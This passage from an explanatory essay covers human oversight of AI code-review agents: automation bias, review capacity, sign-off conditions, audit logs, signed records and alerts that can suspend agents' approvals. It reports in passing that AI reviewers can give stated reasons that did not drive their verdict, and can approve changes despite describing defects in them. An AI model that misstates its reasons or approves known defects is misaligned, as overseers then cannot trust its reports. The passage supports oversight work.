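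At the company Newman and colleagues surveyed, 27% of developers said that at least half the time they came across code that reimplemented something that already existed. Many reviewers evidently notice duplicates, but the survey doesn't measure how many they miss.

### Automation bias

Under Monperrus's proposal, people would mostly see what the agents had already concluded. This invites *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it enough. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an AI's review affects a person's. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, from duplicated code to errors in logic, and 29 developers carried out 72 reviews under three conditions:

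- Some worked without help.
- Some received a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4.
- Some received a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written it themselves, but told the developers that it was automatic.

Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT had raised. This alone doesn't show bias, since many of those issues may have been real. More worryingly, developers with an AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned, while those without help commented on many different parts of the code. The aided group found more minor issues than the unaided group but didn't find more of the serious ones. They also saved no time, even with the complete list of issues, because they had to check each comment against the code.

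GPT-4 is old, and a better reviewer would point people to more of the serious defects. But the effect on attention could become more harmful as agents improve, if people stop looking for defects the agent missed. A person who only checks the agent's findings will miss nearly everything the agent missed, so their sign-off adds little protection.

The experiment didn't test cases where an agent has already approved a change and reported no problems. Bias could well be stronger in those cases, because the person has no comments to check.

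Automation bias can also begin before the review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how an agent might link a change to the wrong problem report and the developer who wrote the change might accept the link without checking. Every reviewer would then judge the change against the wrong purpose.

As a simple precaution, the signer can read the problem report and the code and note any concerns before opening the agent's review. Tufano and colleagues did not test this order, but it gives the signer a chance to look in places the agent didn't mention.

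### How many changes can people read?

Suppose a company receives 400 changes a week, about as many as Vercel's main repository, and a careful review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 133 hours a week. The median developer in Newman and colleagues' survey spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. If each reviewer spent eight hours a week, the company would need 17 reviewers.

| What people read each week | Minutes per change | Total hours | Reviewers at 8 hours each |
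|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 400 changes | 20 | 133 | 17 |
| The riskiest 80 | 20 | 27 | 4 |
| The riskiest 80 | 60 | 80 | 10 |
| The riskiest 80, plus 16 random others | 60 and 20 | 85 | 11 |

If only the riskiest fifth of the 400 weekly changes need human review, the work falls to about 27 hours a week at 20 minutes per change. But risky changes probably need more time than that. A company whose ten reviewers have a total of 80 hours a week could spend 12 minutes on each of the 400 changes or an hour on each of the riskiest 80.

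Which is better depends on how well the company can pick out the dangerous changes. Let *s* be the share of serious defects that are in the selected fifth, *c* the share of those defects that reviewers catch with an hour per change, and *b* the share they catch with 12 minutes for every change. Concentrating on the riskiest fifth catches more defects if:

*s* × *c* > *b*

If reviewers catch half the defects in an hour and 30% in 12 minutes, the selected fifth has to contain more than 60% of the serious defects. If the selection were no better than chance, it would contain 20% of them, and reviewers would catch only 10% of the total. (These catch rates are invented, because nobody seems to have measured them for agents' code.)

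Vercel's classifier gave a HIGH label to over 90% of changes that affected security or data integrity, which is encouraging. But it is easier to recognise that a change concerns security than to predict which change contains a defect. The cache mistake would probably be among the 320 changes that nobody reads.

A company can check its selection by having people read a random sample of those 320 changes. Reading sixteen a week would take a little over five hours. If reviewers found no serious defect in the first ten weeks, the rate could still be as high as 2.3% by Wilson's formula, or about seven defective changes a week. After a year without one, the limit would fall to about 0.5%. The check is therefore slow, and it depends on the readers' ability to spot serious defects.

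### Five conditions for a useful signature

If *D* defective changes reach the signer, who notices the defect with probability *n* and, having noticed it, rejects the change with probability *r*, the signer stops:

*D* × *n* × *r*

If 20 changes are defective and both probabilities are one half, sign-off stops five. It stops none if the signer notices nothing or doesn't dare to reject anything. Four of the conditions below mainly affect *n*, and the last affects *r*.

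The person who signs off should not be the person who requested the change. Someone who gave the agent a wrong instruction will probably find that the result matches what they had in mind. They also want the change to merge, which lowers *r* as well. GitHub enforces this condition for its own coding agent, but companies that use other agents have to enforce it themselves. Many projects apparently don't enforce it, given the 40.1% in Agarwal and colleagues' data.

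The signer must be able to understand the change. Singh and colleagues ran an experiment with 385 developers, which Rahman and colleagues summarise. Labelling code as human or AI-written had no clear effect on whether developers accepted it, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. Keeping changes small therefore helps, as does choosing a signer who knows that part of the system. A company could ask the signer to write one sentence on what the change does and another on what would go wrong if it were faulty. In the cache example, someone who writes "each record stays for 60 seconds" has a reason to check the unit.

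The signer needs time to review the change. In Newman and colleagues' study, the approaches that developers found most helpful included organisational support and resources for review, and moving work back to authors, for example by requiring them to respond to an AI review before asking a colleague to review the change. Authors could also state which parts they have checked themselves. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 33.9% of respondents wanted submitters of AI-written changes to state that they could explain and maintain them, about twice as many as for human-written changes.

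The signer should see which tests ran, who wrote them and what they leave out. The most important difference is between tests written by people and tests written by the author agent, and the signer can't see it if a single green tick covers both.

Finally, the signer has to be able to reject the change without being punished. An interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study mentioned a target of merging three pull requests a week and thought such numbers might count for more in performance reviews. Under a target like that, a rejection sets back the author, who may be the signer's friend or manager. Agents make rejecting a change slightly easier. In the survey, 31% of developers agreed that authors now take comments on their code less personally, and 12% disagreed. But someone still asked for the change and may have promised it to a customer. The company could count a well-founded rejection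 as good work and let a signer refuse a change without proposing a better one.

A company can measure whether its sign-off works by occasionally adding changes with known defects to the review queue, with a safeguard that prevents them from merging. It should tell reviewers that it does this, but not when. The share of these changes that signers reject is an estimate of *n* × *r*. If the review agents also review the same changes, the company can count the defects that the agents approved and a person stopped, which are what justify human sign-off.

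## What should audit logs record, and what can they reveal?

Suppose a review agent approves the product catalogue's cache change on 2 December 2026, with the wrong unit still in it. The shop runs normally until a summer sale seven months later, when the database fails under requests that the cache should have handled. An investigator soon finds the faulty line but has more trouble finding out why the change was merged, because no person read it and the agent keeps no memory of the review. The investigator therefore depends on the *audit log*, the record of who did what in a system and when.

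Selvanayagam and Ghaleb want tools to disclose which products wrote and reviewed a change, their model versions and configurations, what triggered the review, and whether people took part. An investigator also needs the exact code, the evidence the reviewer had, and the rules in force. The sample entry below combines these details, using invented names and versions.

| Record | Sample entry |
|---|---|
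| Change | Pull request 4127, "Cache product records for 60 seconds" |
| Person who started the author agent | Anna, 2 December 2026, 14:02 |
| Author product and model | Scribe 4.1, model of 14 October |
| Author's instructions | Anna's request; project instructions, version 31 |
| Review product and model | Lens 2.8, model of 3 November |
| Reviewer's instructions | Approval policy, version 12 |
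| Trigger and extent of review | Automatic after each push; review completed |
| Files the reviewer saw | All 18 changed lines and the product page; not the cache library's documentation |
| Tests run on the final commit | 212 passed, 3 skipped; none measured how long a record lasts |
| Verdicts | 14:09, commit 51d0: changes requested. 14:21, commit 9f3c: approved. No human review |
| Rule that permitted the merge | One approval; agents may approve changes in the catalogue folder |
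| Last change to that rule | 18 November: Ben added the catalogue folder |
| Merge and deployment | 14:22, commit 9f3c, by auto-merge; live at 14:31 |

The investigator can now see that the reviewer never looked up the cache's unit of time and that no test would have revealed the mistake. Two weeks earlier, a person would still have had to approve the change. This doesn't prove why the reviewer missed the error, but the team knows which test to add and can ask Ben why he changed the rule.

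### Approvals that look the same

An approval's log entry has to record what triggered the review and how much it covered, because an approval doesn't always follow a full examination. Approvals by CodeRabbit's agent usually follow a completed review, according to its *Request changes workflow*. If an administrator allows it, the agent can also approve a change whose review it skipped, for instance because there were too many files. With automatic approvals on, a comment containing a command can produce an approval without a completed review of the latest commit. By default, even the pull request's author can give that command, though a team can forbid this.

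A completed review may also have covered only part of the change. The review tool cubic, for example, may shorten long descriptions and diffs before its approval agent sees them. If the faulty line was cut, the team needs smaller pull requests rather than a better model.

Audit logs should also record refusals. According to Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs*, the agent posts no explanation when it withholds approval, and its approvals on GitHub carry no comment. Without a record of refusals, nobody can calculate what share of changes the agent approves or notice that it refused a change twice before accepting it.

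The AI reviewer's instructions need version numbers because they can change even when the code doesn't. Greptile reads some of its approval settings from a file in the repository and others from an online dashboard, so the repository's history alone can't show which policy applied. According to Stark, changes to the review agent's instructions at Ona need the same senior approval as a new model.

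The program that runs the agents should write the log, and the agents should not be able to edit it. Otherwise the team may have records it can't verify, like the reviews that Claude transcribed in Song's experiment.

### What do GitHub and CodeRabbit record?

No single GitHub log contains everything in the sample entry. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists the fields GitHub stores for each kind of event, and CodeRabbit's *Audit Logs* covers administrative actions in its product.

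| Record | GitHub's audit log | CodeRabbit's audit log |
|---|---|---|
| Who submitted a review | Account, time and whether it was an agent | Not listed |
| Verdict and commit | No field for either in the review event, but a link to the pull request | Not listed |
| Reviewer's model version | No field in the review event | Not listed |
| Rule that permitted a merge | No field in the merge event | Not listed |
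| Changes to the rules | Changes to branch protection, and cases where an administrator overrode it | Changes to CodeRabbit's own configuration |

The investigator can fill some gaps from the pull request, which shows the reviews and their verdicts. The missing rule is harder to recover, because the investigator would have to work backwards from today's settings through every recorded change to find out which rule applied on 2 December.

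On 20 August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced three new audit log events that record who turned its Code Quality service on or off in a repository or changed the service's configuration, and when.

GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes fields that identify the person who initiated an agent's action and, where there is one, the agent's session. Vazquez-Elsayed (2026) reports in *Audit AI Agent Behavior in CI with Session Traces* that in March 2026 GitHub also added a way to trace a commit to the session that produced it. An investigator could use these records to trace the faulty line to Anna's request, but the audit log shows only the last 180 days of agent activity. In the cache example, the investigator checks the log about a month after the relevant entries have dropped out of view.

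The details of a session are available for an even shorter time. GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise* describes a list of sessions from the last 24 hours. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) says some large customers can get the prompts, responses and tool calls, either through an API that holds the last 48 hours or as a continuous stream to their own storage. A company that may need to investigate old approvals therefore has to save the stream from the start. It should also check that the stream includes code reviews, since the announcement names GitHub's coding agents and programming tools but not the reviewer. GitHub limits each record to 1 MB, so it cuts off requests or responses that would exceed the limit and marks the record as truncated.

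CodeRabbit provides details of its reviews outside the audit log. Since September, according to CodeRabbit (2026), the review summary has listed the project guideline files that the agent used, and since late October a status check has listed each stage of the review. Enterprise customers can also retrieve the severity and outcome of individual findings on merged changes. An investigator could assemble much of the sample entry from these sources if someone had saved them with the commit.

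### How signatures protect the record

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has altered the record since it was made. A speaker quoted by LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, asked how a team could verify a year later that a pull request had passed all its checks. On GitHub, the team would have to rely on GitHub's own records. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) points out that an administrator can briefly switch off required reviews and then restore them without the change appearing in the code's history. The change appears only in the platform's audit log.

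Signed attestations let people check such records outside the system that stores them. Git, the program that stores the code's history, identifies each commit by a *hash*, a string of characters calculated from the commit's contents and history. Changing a 60 in the code to 60,000 would produce a different hash. A reviewer can sign a statement such as "I approve commit 9f3c" with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement hasn't been edited since. They can also detect edits to the code, because its hash would no longer match the one in the statement.

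in-toto is an open framework for attestations about the steps by which people and programs produce software. An in-toto attestation can state which commit a package came from, but not whether the team had properly accepted that commit. *Source provenance*, which SLSA requires from Level 2, covers this earlier step. SLSA requires the hosting platform to create it when the branch changes, so that nobody can compose a convenient history afterwards, and to tie it to the exact revision. If a team suspends a rule and merges a change in the meantime, the team can claim continuous enforcement only from a later revision. SLSA leaves the format to each platform, however, so source provenance need not include the review agent's model or instructions.

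Signing each statement separately doesn't reveal deletions. gittuf, a tool that adds a signed log to a Git repository, deals with this by linking the entries. Whenever a branch moves to a new commit, gittuf adds an entry with the branch's name, the new commit's hash and the previous entry's hash. Removing or changing an entry in the middle breaks the link to the next one. Someone could still cut off the end of the log, but anyone who had kept a copy of the latest entry would notice.

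gittuf stores approvals as separate signed attestations. Its policy can require, for example, signatures from two of three named key holders before the main branch moves. Anyone with a copy of the repository can then check the branch's history against the policy that applied at the time, without trusting GitHub's settings.

By its own description, gittuf is still an incubating project at OpenSSF. Its GitHub App can turn GitHub approvals into attestations, but GitHub performs the merge and has no key that the policy recognises.

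A signature proves that someone with the key signed a statement, but not that the statement is right. The cache approval could carry a valid signature and still be wrong. If Anna holds the review agent's key, the signature doesn't even show that the agent took part.

### Are the reviewer's reasons evidence?

Suppose the agent wrote that it approved the cache change because "the expiry time is correct and the tests cover it". This may not be how it reached its verdict. A language model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text, so it can write a plausible reason whether or not that reason influenced the decision. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite research that found AI review comments can lack a basis in the code they describe. The stated reasons can also conflict with the verdict. In the Django experiment, reviewers described a defect but approved the change anyway.

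The reasons are still useful as claims that the investigator can check. In the sample entry, the list of files shows that the reviewer never saw the cache's documentation, and the test record contradicts the claim about coverage. A log therefore needs the files and tests as well as the explanation. GitHub displays an agent's reasons and confidence only when the agent sorts problem reports, which GitHub calls issues, according to *About automation rationale and approvals*.

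If the same model is still available, the team can test whether a stated reason mattered. Suppose the agent said it approved a change because of its tests. The team could remove the tests from a copy of the change and run the review several times with the same instructions. If the agent approved just as often, the tests probably weren't why it approved the original. The team still wouldn't know the real reason, but it could avoid relying on the stated one.

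### How many approvals should auditors read?

Auditors can investigate a known fault or look for unknown ones by reviewing a random sample of approved changes. The sampling requires a complete list of approvals.

Suppose 1% of the approved changes are defective and auditors recognise every defect they read. Each change they draw is sound with probability 0.99, so the chance that *n* changes are all sound is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one defect, this must be no more than 5%:

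0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln 0.99, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditors therefore need to examine 299 changes. If they notice only half of the defects, each change reveals one with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the calculation becomes:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6

They now need to read 598 changes instead of 299. At 20 minutes per change, that takes about 200 hours instead of 100. A company that reads 16 random changes a week would need 38 weeks instead of 19.

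(These figures assume that the sample is a small part of all approvals. If the agent had approved only 1,000 changes, ten of them defective, 258 would be enough for auditors who miss nothing.)

The vendor may well replace the model over so many weeks. If auditors read 150 approvals by the old model and 149 by the new one, they have too few from either to reach the 95% chance. If the log records the model version, they can draw a separate, large enough sample for each model.

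The log also lets auditors pick out suspicious approvals, such as those where the reviewer saw a shortened version of the change or reversed an earlier rejection without any new code. These may well contain more defects than a random sample, so auditors can't use them to estimate the overall defect rate. When auditors do find a defect, they can search for other changes that the same model approved under the same instructions. After the sale, for instance, the team could look up every approved change that sets an expiry time.

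### Alerts and stopping rules

A log can't stop a change that goes live before anyone reads the entry. In the sample, the change went live ten minutes after approval. In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, where both times were available, the median wait for the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when a different product had written the change and 4.7 minutes when the same product had. Since late September, CodeRabbit has also let customers set rules that automatically merge low-risk changes once the required checks and reviews have passed.

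If a program can verify something from the audit log, that check should be required before the merge instead of triggering an alert afterward. A program can compare the approved commit with the one about to merge, confirm that the review is complete, and reject an approval if the reviewer saw only part of the change. Immediately before its agent approves, CodeRabbit already checks that the commit hasn't changed.

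Alerts are better for events that may be legitimate but need an explanation. Someone should promptly investigate whenever an administrator removes branch protection, lowers the number of required approvals or overrides a rule, all of which GitHub logs. The same applies to a new review model or a change to the approval policy. These events should be rare enough for a person to check each one.

An alert for unusual approval patterns needs a threshold. Suppose an agent normally approves 70% of changes and reviews 50 a day. If each verdict were independent, it would approve at least 42 on 1.8% of days by chance. An alert at 42 would cause four or five false alarms in 250 working days, while an alert at 44 would cause less than one. But the higher threshold would take longer to reveal a reviewer that had become slightly too lenient. A sudden rise can also mean that the changes were easier that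 day, so a person should first read some of the approvals.

An alert shortens the delay only if it triggers a response. A *stopping rule* states in advance what will suspend agents' approvals, as Vercel's limits on reverts and rollbacks did for its experiment. Other grounds could be an unexplained change to branch protection or a serious defect in the random sample. If an agent approves 230 changes a week, roughly the number at Vercel, and the company reviews its figures weekly, up to 230 more changes could merge before it reacts. If those approvals are spread evenly over a 40-hour week, an alert that suspends them within half an hour reduces that number to about three.

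The suspension also has to cover approvals the agent has already given. CodeRabbit warns that turning off automatic approvals doesn't remove the agent's existing reviews, so a team must dismiss the ones on open pull requests itself. The team should turn off auto-merge first, or some of those pull requests may merge before their approvals are dismissed.

An alert of this kind would not have caught the cache change, because its log entry looks like that of any other routine approval. For such changes, a team can add a waiting period between merging and deployment, but this helps only if someone or something examines the change during that time.
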